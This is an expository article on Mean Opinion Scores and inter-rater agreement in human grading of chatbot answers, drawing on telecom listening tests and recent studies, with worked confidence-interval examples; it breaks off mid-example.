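# Mean Opinion Scores and inter-rater agreement in the grading of chatbot answers

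## Why chatbot answers are graded by human opinion

A Mean Opinion Score (MOS) is the arithmetic mean of the ratings that several people give to the same thing on a fixed scale, usually from 1 to 5. Telephone engineers developed it to measure how good a call sounds. Researchers now also use it to grade chatbot answers when a question has no single correct wording that a computer could check for. Many also report an inter-rater agreement statistic, such as Cohen's kappa or Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much the raters agree. A high MOS is a weaker result when the raters disagree, and the mean alone does not show whether they do.

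In chatbot grading, an item is one chatbot's answer to one question. A rater is a person who grades items, and a rating is the grade one rater gives to one item. A rater with professional knowledge of the question's field is usually called a subject-matter expert. A rubric is a set of written criteria for each grade. If four chatbots each answer four questions, there are sixteen items, and five raters who grade all of them produce eighty ratings.

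### Where string matching breaks down

Many questions can be graded without a human rater. If a chatbot must choose among options A to D, a program can compare its choices with the answer key and count the matches. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) scored 305 multiple-choice questions this way in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* Their other 737 questions require free-text answers, ranging from a short statement of a rule to the analysis of a whole case. They note that these questions have no single correct wording. For example, two lawyers can both answer correctly in almost entirely different words.

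BLEU and ROUGE, two long-standing measures, score an answer by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference answer that experts have already accepted as correct. Manrique and colleagues report such measures but do not rely on them for legal correctness, because the scores depend on reuse of the reference's exact wording and are low even for good answers. Wrong answers can also score high. Adding "not" to a twenty-word reference answer can reverse its meaning while leaving nearly every word the same.

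*VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a set of quiz questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. One question was which regions of India cyclones often strike, and the reference answer was the east coastal regions. A model instead named four states on that coast. Its answer was correct and more detailed than the reference, but it scored zero on both exact matching and word overlap.

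Akkiraju and colleagues tested how far such scores can mislead by having five native Telugu speakers rate 400 answers from 1 to 5 and comparing each automatic score with the average human rating. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.37 for exact matching and 0.49 for word overlap. A correlation of 1 would mean that both methods put the answers in the same order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. Automated graders, which are language models that grade in place of a person, reached up to 0.86. They also made mistakes. One gave "March 23" the lowest possible grade because the reference answer spelled out the number.

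Automated graders are still used, mainly because they cost less. The fifteen models in the Colombian study produced a total of 11,055 free-text answers, and Manrique and colleagues call automatic scoring at that scale a practical necessity. Even so, they had legal experts grade a sample without knowing which model had written each answer, and checked the automatic scores against the experts' grades. Both studies use human ratings as the standard.

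### Types of data, reliability and validity

The arithmetic a rating allows depends on the type of data. Nominal data are categories without order, such as the labels "off topic", "outdated" and "self-contradictory" for faulty answers. Ordinal data are ordered categories. The rubric of Akkiraju and colleagues is ordinal and runs from 1 for an irrelevant answer, through 3 for a partially correct one, to 5 for an accurate and complete one. A 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, but the wording does not guarantee that the two steps are the same size. Interval data are numbers with equal steps, such as degrees Celsius. Taking the mean of ratings from 1 to 5 treats ordinal data as interval data. This is common practice, but critics of the MOS regularly object to it.

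Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent ratings of the same items give the same result. Validity is the degree to which ratings measure what they are meant to measure, such as correctness. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Someone who weighs 70 kilograms will see 72 every time. Another scale might give the same person readings of 68, 71, 73 and 68, which are less reliable but average 70, the person's true weight.

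*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier in linking reliability and validity to two kinds of measurement error. Random error makes results vary when someone repeats the same procedure, which reduces reliability. Systematic error, or bias, pushes every result in the same direction, which reduces validity. Averaging many readings reduces random error but not bias.

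Agreement statistics bear on reliability. Five engineers who all learned the same outdated figure will agree perfectly about an answer that repeats it, and all five will be wrong. Validity is harder to establish, partly because the thing to be measured is often abstract. Weight has a physical definition to fall back on, and "a good answer" does not. Chehbouni and colleagues describe four levels between such an idea and a number:

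- the background concept, with the full range of meanings people attach to it (a good answer, in every sense);
- the systematized concept, which is the narrower definition a researcher adopts (technically correct and complete, say);
- the measure, meaning the scoring procedure (a 1 to 5 scale with its instructions);
- the scores themselves.

A researcher may define a good answer too narrowly, or define it well and then write instructions that raters read differently. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue on similar grounds in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists know, and that machine-learning researchers should borrow their tools. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on tests for language models, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when the link between a test and the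 concept behind it is weak.

### From telephone lines to factual claims

Telephone companies had to measure opinion long before chatbots existed, because the quality of a line depends on how callers judge it. *Models for the Subjective Effects of Loss, Noise, and Talker Echo* (1976) describes ten years of such tests at Bell Laboratories, the American telephone company's research arm. Several hundred volunteers made several thousand test calls, some in a laboratory and some during normal business, while engineers varied the volume loss, the noise and the echo of the speaker's own voice. After each call, the volunteer rated it on a five-category scale of excellent, good, fair, poor or unsatisfactory. Planners used the results to estimate how a change to the network would affect callers' opinions.

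The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, turned procedures of this kind into international recommendations. Recommendation P.80, *Methods for Subjective Determination of Transmission Quality* (1993), has an annex on absolute category rating, in which a person grades each sample separately by choosing one of a few ordered categories. Its successor, P.800, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), is still in force.

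A typical test of telephone equipment has between 20 and 100 listeners, according to the *Listening Experiment Archive* of the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, an American government laboratory. The laboratory often seats them in sound-isolated rooms because background noise would affect their judgment. The listeners hear short recorded passages and rate each one excellent, good, fair, poor or bad. The experimenters afterwards convert these words to the numbers 5 to 1.

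As use of the score spread, a bare "MOS of 3.8" became ambiguous. It could describe how a line sounds to someone who only listens or how well a two-way conversation goes on it, and it could come from people's ratings or from a formula that predicts them. ITU's *Mean Opinion Score (MOS) Terminology* (2003), recommendation P.800.1, provided labels to distinguish these cases, and the current version, ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* (2016), extends them to talking quality and video. A companion text, ITU's *Mean opinion score interpretation and reporting* (2016), explains how to interpret and report the scores. The labels in P.800.1 cover audio, video and audiovisual quality, but not the correctness of a statement.

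That gap in the labels reflects a difference in what the raters are judging. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, state the assumption behind listening tests as an axiom: as the number of votes grows, their mean converges to the true quality of the recording. They allow for listeners who are habitually harsh or lenient. Each such listener adds a personal bias to the true quality, and with enough votes the mean settles at

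true quality + average bias of the raters.

The axiom therefore holds only if the biases average to zero. This is easy to accept for sound, because the quality of a telephone line is largely a matter of how it sounds to people, and there is little else about it that all of them could miss.

A claim about the world, such as whether a modem can perform a certain function, is true or false whatever raters think of it. If most raters share a misconception, their average bias is no longer zero, and adding a thousand raters with the same training will make the mean more precise without removing the error. However, a rater who doubts a claim about a modem can often look up the specification, whereas Pieper and Voran observe that the underlying truth about a recording is never knowable in practice.

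### An example from Ericsson

In May 2023 two researchers at Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telephone network equipment, applied the telephone engineers' Mean Opinion Score to chatbots. In *Observations on LLMs for Telecom Domain*, Soman and Ranjani (2023) wanted to know whether chatbots could be the first point of contact for customers of business wireless products. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Bard, and a version of Meta's LLaMA available through the public site HuggingChat. These models have long been superseded, and the Colombian study of 2026 used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the Ericsson scores don't show what chatbots can do now. The study is still a useful example of the method because it is small and its design is easy to follow.

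Most of the paper's experiments concern routers from one manufacturer, Cradlepoint, and the authors could compare those answers with published datasheets. They used a different method for four questions about 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, because they thought that assessing these answers might be subjective. Three are general questions about the layers of the 5G radio spectrum, the different 5G architectures and the uses of mid-band 5G. The fourth asks whether a single modem can steer traffic between data connections on LTE, the previous generation, or between 5G network slices, which are separate virtual networks running on shared equipment. Every model received the same prompt, which told it to answer briefly and to say when it did not know.

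Five subject-matter experts, each with at least ten years in telecoms and recent involvement in AI projects for the industry, then rated the answers independently from 1 to 5. A 1 stood for low relevance and a 5 for high relevance, which the authors explain in brackets as technical correctness and completeness. Soman and Ranjani report these mean ratings:

| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | LLaMA |
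|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Spectrum layers | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 2. Architectures | 2.6 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 3. Uses of mid-band | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 4. Single modem | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Average | 2.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Each cell is the mean of five whole-number grades. GPT-4's 5.0 on the second question means that all five experts gave the top grade. Most other cells are less informative, because the paper prints the means without the individual ratings. GPT-4's 4.4 on the first question is a total of 22 points, which could be two 5s and three 4s, or four 5s and a 2. GPT-4 has the highest average across the questions and LLaMA the lowest, but Soman and Ranjani's statement that GPT-4 was consistently highest and LLaMA lowest does not hold for every question. Bard ties with GPT-4 on the fourth, and GPT-3.5 comes last on the second, with 2.6 against LLaMA's 3.0.

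The study reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.316 for agreement among the experts over the sixteen items and calls it fair. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity, so the experts achieved a little under a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. That seems modest for five experienced specialists, though some of the shortfall may come from the statistic. Fleiss' kappa treats grades as nominal data, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as much as one between 1 and 5. The MOS in the same study treats the same grades as interval data.

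Even if the experts noticed every technical error, the scale would still leave room for doubt because it combines relevance, correctness and completeness in one number. A 3 may mean a correct answer that leaves out half of what it should contain, or a complete answer with a mistake. Two experts who see the same strengths and faults can still give different grades because one of them minds omissions more.

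These qualities also don't always rise and fall together. Manrique and colleagues used automated graders to score fifteen models separately on relevance and correctness. The two scores had a rank correlation of −0.46, so models whose answers kept closer to the question tended to be less correct. Amazon's Nova Lite had the second-highest score for relevance and the lowest for correctness. On a combined scale, such a model could land in the middle, next to one with low relevance and high correctness.

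## How the ratings are collected

Researchers settle much of what a rating can show before anyone grades an answer, when they choose the questions, the scale and the raters.

Researchers typically put the same list of questions to every model, save the answers, remove the models' names and shuffle the order. They brief the raters, often with a few practice items, and show them the answers one at a time or in pairs. The raters enter their grades in an online form or a spreadsheet. Some items may be hidden attention checks.

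### Questions, blinding and instructions

Raters' time is expensive, and choosing questions that separate the models quickly saves some of it. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) proposes starting with the questions on which two models' answers differ most, so that fewer comparisons end in a tie. This is an efficient way to find the better model, but the average grade on such a set is a poor guide to everyday performance because the set leaves out most of the questions that both models answer equally well.

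Vague questions cause disagreement that has little to do with the answers. In HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, physicians read a chatbot's answer to a health question and mark whether it meets a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording as when it was clear. The odds were not higher for questions on which medicine is unsettled. Unclear questions explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but they are one of the few causes that researchers can fix in advance. A telecoms question that doesn't name the modem or its software version could cause engineers to disagree in the same way.

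Raters should not know which model wrote an answer, since they may favour a company they like. Even with the model's name removed, an answer's style can reveal which model wrote it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare the work of AI models with that of human experts on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers removed the models' names from the files, but they concede that graders may still have guessed. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Removing these traces would have meant editing the work being graded.

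Raters may also favour whichever answer comes first. Studies that show two answers side by side therefore usually randomise the order, as in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), where 100 university students compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform. Randomising gives each model the first position about equally often, so the effect largely cancels out over many comparisons, even if individual raters still favour the first answer. Order also matters when raters score answers one at a time, because a mediocre answer can look good after three bad ones, and raters grow tired. If every rater sees the same sequence, the same model may get lower scores each time, and adding more raters won't correct this.

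Raters receive instructions on what to do when the qualities they are judging conflict. In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) tested a language model for 101 languages by asking people to choose the better of two answers. Their instructions ranked the criteria: first whether the answer does what the question asks, then grammar, then whether it makes sense, and last, personal taste. The raters attended an online briefing and could discuss difficult cases in a shared chat channel. Such discussion helps raters read the rules in the same way, but it also makes their judgments less independent, because two raters who settle a case in the chat and both record the result are recording one opinion twice.

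### Grading one answer or choosing between two

In absolute category rating, the method used in the telephone tests, a rater grades each answer on its own, from Excellent down to Bad. Chatbot studies often label the grades with other words or just numbers. In pairwise choice, the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, usually with the option of a tie.

Absolute ratings can be averaged directly into a Mean Opinion Score, and they can show that every model did badly. But they require raters to share a standard, which is hard to achieve even with careful preparation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), 31 models answered 90 questions, mostly about Korean culture and society, and fifteen native speakers graded the answers from 1 to 5. The raters had half an hour of training, a detailed rubric and a reference answer worth a 5, and they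 had to justify their grades. Two raters graded each answer. They gave the same grade 52.2% of the time, differed by one point 30.7% of the time, and differed by two or more points 17.1% of the time.

Raters agreed most on the poorest answers, and agreement fell steadily as the answers improved. A refusal, or an answer that drifts into English, is easy to recognise as bad, while the difference between a 4 and a 5 is less clear. Agreement therefore depends partly on which answers are in the test, and adding a weak model would probably raise it. Patwardhan and colleagues also found the most agreement on the work of the least capable models.

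A harsh rater and a lenient one can still pick the same winner in a pairwise choice. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared pairwise choice with single scores in experts' judgments of aesthetic quality. The harshest expert's single scores averaged 2.30 and the most lenient expert's averaged 3.65, while the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Pairwise choice brought their rankings somewhat closer together. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.777 to 0.923, compared with 0.714 to 0.870 for single scores.

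*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference in a test with practising lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions of the work for each of 30 realistic legal tasks, using prompts designed to produce three levels of quality. The lawyers scored the versions against a list of detailed criteria and also chose between pairs of them. The rank correlation with the intended quality order averaged 0.908 for the choices and 0.150 for the scores, and choosing took less than half as long as scoring.

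That gap looks larger than it is. With only three versions per task, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. Yang and colleagues also measured how often individual judgments favoured the version meant to be better. The rates were 0.669 and 0.542, where guessing would give about 0.5. The intended order isn't a perfect standard, since a lawyer could have good reasons to prefer a version that the prompt was meant to make worse. The lawyers' scores were also totals of many small criteria, so the experiment didn't test a single grade from 1 to 5.

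Pairwise choice also needs more judgments as the number of models grows, because *k* models form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs per question. The four models in the Ericsson study form six pairs, so the five experts would have made 120 choices instead of 80 grades. Fifteen models form 105 pairs. A cheaper design compares each model with one fixed opponent. *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the company Cohere, does this and computes

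win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses).

If a tie counts as half a win, a model with 400 wins, 160 ties and 240 losses has a win rate of 480/800, or 0.60. This number depends on the opponent, and it doesn't show whether any answer was right, because the less wrong of two wrong answers still wins. Üstün and colleagues addressed the second problem by offering raters two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad". Cohere's raters graded each answer from 1 to 5 before choosing between them. These grades supply some of the missing information, although raters who could see both answers were hardly grading each on its own.

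### How far the two methods agree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two ways of rating the same answers. People graded each answer on its own from 1 to 7 and separately compared answers in pairs. The researchers then converted the grades into choices, treating the answer with the higher grade as the winner and equal grades as a tie. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the result differed from the direct choice. This figure includes cases where one method gave a tie and the other a winner, so outright reversals were less common. The mismatches tended to involve answers of similar quality, but some raters also seemed to apply different criteria in each method. They gave higher single grades to answers with a lot of information, and preferred the more accurate answer when they saw two together.

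The rating method can even change which model comes out ahead. Bansal and colleagues improved a model in two ways, one based on grades and the other on pairwise choices. When people compared pairs of answers, the choice-based version gained 11.2 percentage points over the original and the grade-based version gained 5.3. When people graded answers one at a time, the choice-based version gained 4 points and the grade-based version gained 5, a difference small enough to be chance.

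Raters still disagree when they choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. Üstün and colleagues had only one rater judge most comparisons, which leaves no way to measure agreement. They therefore collected a second set of choices on 100 prompts in each of five languages. The two sets matched 67.4% of the time on average, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.38. Agreement ranged from 57% in Serbian to 77% in Russian. In French, their model Aya's win rate against a baseline model was 72% in the first round and 58% in the second. The first figure seems to cover 200 prompts and the second 100, so the different prompts may explain part of the drop.

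Other studies report similar levels of agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

| Study | Agreement on pairwise choices | How the study counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 62.7% | One rater against the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side chose a tie |
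| Üstün and colleagues | 67.4% | First choice against a repeat |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 70.8% | Pairs of graders, with half credit for a tie against a win |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | 71.4% | Pairs of experts |

These figures are higher than the 52.2% in the Korean study, but the comparison overstates the advantage of pairwise choice, because raters who pick from three or four options will match each other by chance more often than raters who pick from five. Agreement also varied by subject. Among the research reports, Fleiss' kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts.

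Side-by-side viewing may also magnify small differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) argues that it leads graders to give too much weight to tone and style, and that their choices can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Its experiments used automated graders, so they don't show how often human graders do the same.

### Scale points, labels and criteria

HealthBench uses two categories, most MOS studies use five, and Bansal and colleagues used seven. More points let raters record finer distinctions but also create more chances to differ by one point. In the Korean study, counting a one-point difference as a match would raise agreement from 52.2% to 82.9%. A two-category scale hides many of these differences, because a 4 and a 5 both become "met". It also makes chance agreement more likely. HealthBench's physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, and two people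 choosing it at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases.

A long scale helps only if raters use its full range. Bansal and colleagues collected grades on a seven-point scale. About 80% of the grades were above 4, and raters gave a large share of the answers the top grade. When most answers score near the top, the scale leaves little room to distinguish good answers from excellent ones.

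Labels help give each number the same meaning for all raters. The Ericsson study explained only the ends of its scale, so each expert had to decide what a 3 meant. Malekzadeh, Gheibi and Mohades (2021), in *PREDICT*, labelled every point. They had built a Persian reverse dictionary, a program that suggests words to fit a description, and raters scored each suggestion as completely irrelevant, slightly relevant, surely relevant, an acceptable match or a perfect match. The researchers illustrated these labels with examples from real dictionaries. But labels don't make the steps between points equal. The step from "surely relevant" to "acceptable match" may be larger than the step from "acceptable match" to "perfect match". None of these studies compared ratings of the same items with and without labels, so it is hard to say how much labels improve agreement.

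A single overall grade is quick to give, but it can hide what raters disagree about. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were in form, in meaning and overall. The correlation between raters was 0.688 for form, 0.445 for meaning and 0.467 overall, so the overall ratings alone would not have shown that raters agreed much more about form than about meaning.

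A rater's separate grades may not be independent. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research on the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a piece of work influences the grade for each criterion. An engineer who admires a clear, well-organised answer may give it a high mark for correctness without checking every claim. *Too Good to Be Real?* put two questions on one page and told raters to treat them as separate, but raters may still have let one rating influence the other.

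### Crowdworkers and subject-matter experts

Bell Laboratories could use ordinary volunteers because anyone who makes telephone calls can judge how a call sounds. Many chatbot studies rely on crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. They can judge whether an answer is clear or polite, but most can't tell whether a claim about network slices is true and may go by how confident it sounds.

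The qualifications raters need depend on what they are asked to judge. Üstün and colleagues recruited people by their self-reported command of a language, which suits a test of multilingual writing, and paid them 30 Canadian dollars an hour. The students in *Too Good to Be Real?* regularly used discussion platforms, so they were well placed to judge which answer looked like a real user's.

The professionals who wrote the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one applicant in ten got through. OpenAI recruited other professionals in the same occupations to do the grading. These graders spent over an hour on each comparison on average and wrote detailed reasons for their choices. Three graders judged each of three attempts per task, making nine comparisons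 per task and 1,980 per model. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at about $48,500 for 30 tasks, although much of it was unpaid.

These papers use "expert" loosely. Malekzadeh and colleagues describe their 29 raters as experts in Persian linguistics, but in their acknowledgements they thank students of linguistics and Persian literature for the scoring. Ten of the fifteen Korean raters were "hired experts", whose stated requirements were native Korean and a bachelor's degree. Even real experts may grade answers outside their specialty. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for an effect of physicians grading within their own specialty and found none, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could have missed a real effect.

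### Attention checks and excluded raters

Researchers can test raters' attention with catch items, which have an obvious answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical answers, and raters gave these the maximum similarity score in all sixteen first-round judgments. The raters also saw some ordinary pairs twice, the second time in reverse order, and no score changed by more than one point. Catch items can detect raters who aren't reading, but not those who read carefully without knowing the subject.

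Having raters judge the same items twice shows how much of the disagreement would remain if one person did all the grading. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged some pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers also discarded 151 of their 972 main judgments because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other irregular behaviour.

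Malekzadeh and colleagues instead excluded raters for disagreeing with the others. For each list of items, they measured agreement between every pair of raters using weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. They averaged each rater's kappas with all the others and dropped anyone whose average was below 0.41. On average, about 27 of the 29 raters remained, and only their scores went into the MOS. Malekzadeh and colleagues call these raters "valid", but the test measures agreement, which is a matter of reliability.

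Excluding raters whose average agreement with the others is low can remove someone who clicks at random, but it also raises agreement by construction. Suppose that four of five raters have a kappa of 0.6 with one another, and the fifth has a kappa of 0.2 with each of them. The average over all ten pairs is 0.44. The rule excludes the fifth rater, whose own average is 0.2, and the average over the remaining six pairs is 0.60, even though nobody has changed a grade.

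The fifth rater may also be the one who is right. If four engineers give an outdated answer a 5 and the only one who has read the new specification gives it a 1, the MOS is 4.2. Removing that engineer's rating raises it to 5.0. Removing raters mattered less in the Persian study, where dropping two of 29 changes a mean by less than 0.3 points, but many expert panels are as small as Ericsson's.

Son and colleagues removed answers instead of raters. They left out every answer whose two grades differed by at least two points and averaged the grades for the rest. Large gaps often came with grading times that were very short or over 1,000 seconds, which gave them some grounds for suspecting carelessness. But the rule also discards answers that two careful people read differently, and those may be the hardest ones to grade. A rule based on catch items or grading times avoids this problem because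 it doesn't depend on whether a rater agrees with the others.

Excluding unusual raters may do little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians from the HealthBench data, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their marks. Most of the rest came from particular cases on which physicians disagreed, even when they were neither harsh nor lenient in general.

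## Computing a Mean Opinion Score and its uncertainty

A Mean Opinion Score from five raters describes the opinion of those five people. Readers usually want to know what other qualified people would think, so the score needs an estimate of how much it might change with a different panel, usually a confidence interval.

If *n* raters give an item the grades x₁ to xₙ, the score is

MOS = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

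The standard deviation *s* measures how widely the grades spread around that mean:

s = √( [(x₁ − MOS)² + … + (xₙ − MOS)²] / (n − 1) ).

The 95% confidence interval is

MOS ± t × s / √n.

Statisticians call s / √n the standard error. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger for small panels because a few grades estimate the true spread only roughly. It is 2.78 for five raters and 2.07 for 24, and it approaches 1.96 as the panel grows. If researchers repeated a study many times with new raters from the same population, about 95% of the intervals would contain the whole population's mean grade. The interval does not measure whether the population's grades are correct.

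### A worked example with invented grades

The individual grades below are invented, but they reproduce the Ericsson study's four means for its first question.

| Chatbot | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Expert E | MOS | s | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.45 | 2.24 to 3.36 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.4 | 0.55 | 3.72 to 5.08 |
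| Bard | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.2 | 0.45 | 3.64 to 4.76 |
| LLaMA | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 1.64 to 2.76 |

For GPT-4, the three 4s each lie 0.4 below the mean and the two 5s lie 0.6 above it. The squared distances add up to 1.2. Dividing by 4 gives 0.3, and the square root is 0.548. Dividing that by √5 gives a standard error of 0.245, and multiplying by 2.776 gives 0.68. GPT-4's score is therefore 4.4 ± 0.68, and the same steps give 4.2 ± 0.56 for Bard. Each interval contains the other chatbot's mean, so the ratings from these five raters do not show a clear difference between the two.

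When the same people have graded both chatbots, it is better to subtract one grade from the other for each rater and calculate an interval for the differences. Checking whether the chatbots' separate intervals overlap is only a rough guide. GPT-4's lead over Bard is 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0 points, which averages 0.2 ± 0.56, so the true difference could easily be zero or favour Bard. Bard's lead over GPT-3.5 averages 1.4 ± 0.68, which is clearly above zero.

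The experts' real grades cannot have separated GPT-4 from Bard on this question either. Grades are whole numbers, so for a lead of 0.2 the five differences between the two chatbots' grades must add up to one point. Those differences vary least when four are 0 and one is 1, and any other pattern would give a wider interval. The real intervals could also be much wider than those from the invented grades. For example, four 5s and a 2 also average 4.4, but their interval is ±1.67.

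The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so halving it takes four times as many raters. If the differences kept the same pattern, with one rater in five preferring GPT-4 by a point, it would take about twenty raters to show that the lead of 0.2 was more than chance.

Pinson (2020), in *Confidence Intervals for Subjective Tests and Objective Metrics*, used tests of speech, images and video to estimate how far apart two scores must usually be to differ significantly in a paired t-test. The gap at which about 95% of pairs did so was 0.5 points with 24 raters, 0.7 with 15, 1.1 with nine and 1.5 with six. These figures come from carefully run tests, and she treats them as a lower limit. Grades of chatbot answers may be more or less consistent than grades of video clips, but the figures suggest that a panel of five can reliably detect only large differences.

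### Why the spread depends on the mean

A mean alone can hide disagreement between raters. The grades 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and the grades 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 both have a mean of 3.0, but their standard deviations are 0 and 2. Every rater in the first set found the answer middling, while in the second set two thought it excellent and two thought it bad. For a technical answer, such a split may mean that the raters disagree about a fact. The 95% confidence interval for the second set, 3.0 ± 2.48, is wider than the whole scale.

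The standard deviation is harder to interpret near the ends of the scale, where there is less room for disagreement. A mean of 5.0 is possible only if every grade is a 5. At a mean of *m* on a scale from 1 to 5, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, can be no larger than

(m − 1) × (5 − m).

The maximum occurs when every rater chooses either 1 or 5. It is 4 at a mean of 3.0, but only 0.76 at a mean of 4.8. (These figures divide by *n* when calculating the variance. Dividing by *n* − 1, as above, gives slightly larger values.)

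Real raters seldom disagree that much. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics*, set out a rule from an earlier paper, *SOS: The MOS is not enough!* (2011), where SOS stands for the standard deviation of opinion scores. According to the rule, the variance in a given study is roughly a constant fraction *a* of the maximum:

variance = a × (m − 1) × (5 − m).

Pieper and Voran report that the median value of *a* was 0.24 across 28 sets of ratings from many kinds of test. With *a* at 0.25, the expected standard deviation is 1.0 at a mean of 3.0 and 0.44 at a mean of 4.8. A chatbot with a high score therefore tends to have a small standard deviation, even if its raters are no more consistent than those who graded a mediocre one. In *Confidence Interval Estimators for MOS Values* (2018), Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues advise checking a study's design if *a*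 exceeds 0.25 on a five-point scale, because a hidden factor may be influencing the grades. In a chatbot study, that could be a question that raters understood in two ways.

The interval is also unreliable near the ends of the scale. GPT-4's extends to 5.08, although the highest possible rating is 5, because the formula is symmetrical around the mean and ignores the scale's limits. Hoßfeld and colleagues point out that simply cutting the interval off at 5 is incorrect, and doing so would leave the lower end unchanged. When the raters are unanimous, the interval has no width at all. On the second question, all five Ericsson experts gave GPT-4 a 5, so the formula yields 5.0 ± 0, even though a sixth expert might have given a 4.

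One alternative is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is designed for proportions. To use it, we can treat each grade as a number of successes in four attempts, so a 1 is no successes and a 5 is four. The invented grades for GPT-4 then amount to 17 successes in 20 attempts, which gives an interval of 3.48 to 4.87 when converted back to the five-point scale. The interval for Bard is 3.25 to 4.77, and for the five unanimous 5s it is 4.33 to 5.

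Hoßfeld and colleagues compared such methods by simulating ratings with known true means across the whole scale. When the variance was high, t-based intervals contained the true mean 93% of the time on average, but only 55% of the time for the least favourable mean. Clopper–Pearson intervals had the same average width and contained the true mean 97% of the time on average, and 93% of the time for the least favourable mean. When the simulated raters avoided the grades 1 and 5, the Clopper–Pearson intervals were unnecessarily wide, averaging 0.87 points against 0.51 for the t-based intervals. The extra width is acceptable for a small panel and scores near the top of the scale.

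A simpler precaution is to publish the share of raters who gave each grade. Telephone companies have long used the percentages of users who judge a service "good or better" and "poor or worse". The grades 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 have the same mean as five 3s, but both percentages are 40% for the first set and zero for the second.

### The dispute over averaging ordinal grades

All these calculations assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. If the grades are only ordered categories, any numbers that keep the order would serve equally well. If the top grade counts as 6 instead of 5, the five 3s still average 3.0, but 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 now averages 3.4. If instead the bottom grade counts as 0 and the top grade stays at 5, that second set averages 2.6. Two answers that tie on the usual numbering can therefore finish in either order, depending on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

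Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, the agree-or-disagree scales common in questionnaires. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the categories as equally spaced numbers. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can produce three kinds of error. Two groups' means can differ when their underlying opinions are equal on average, match when those opinions differ, or put the groups in the wrong order. Averaging several ordinal ratings does not fix the problem.

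An invented example shows how the order can reverse. Suppose that raters hold opinions on a continuous scale and round them to the nearest grade, so that anything above 4.5 becomes a 5. Opinions of chatbot A average 4.5 and vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Opinions of chatbot B average 5.0 but have a standard deviation of 2. A hundred raters would then give roughly these grades:

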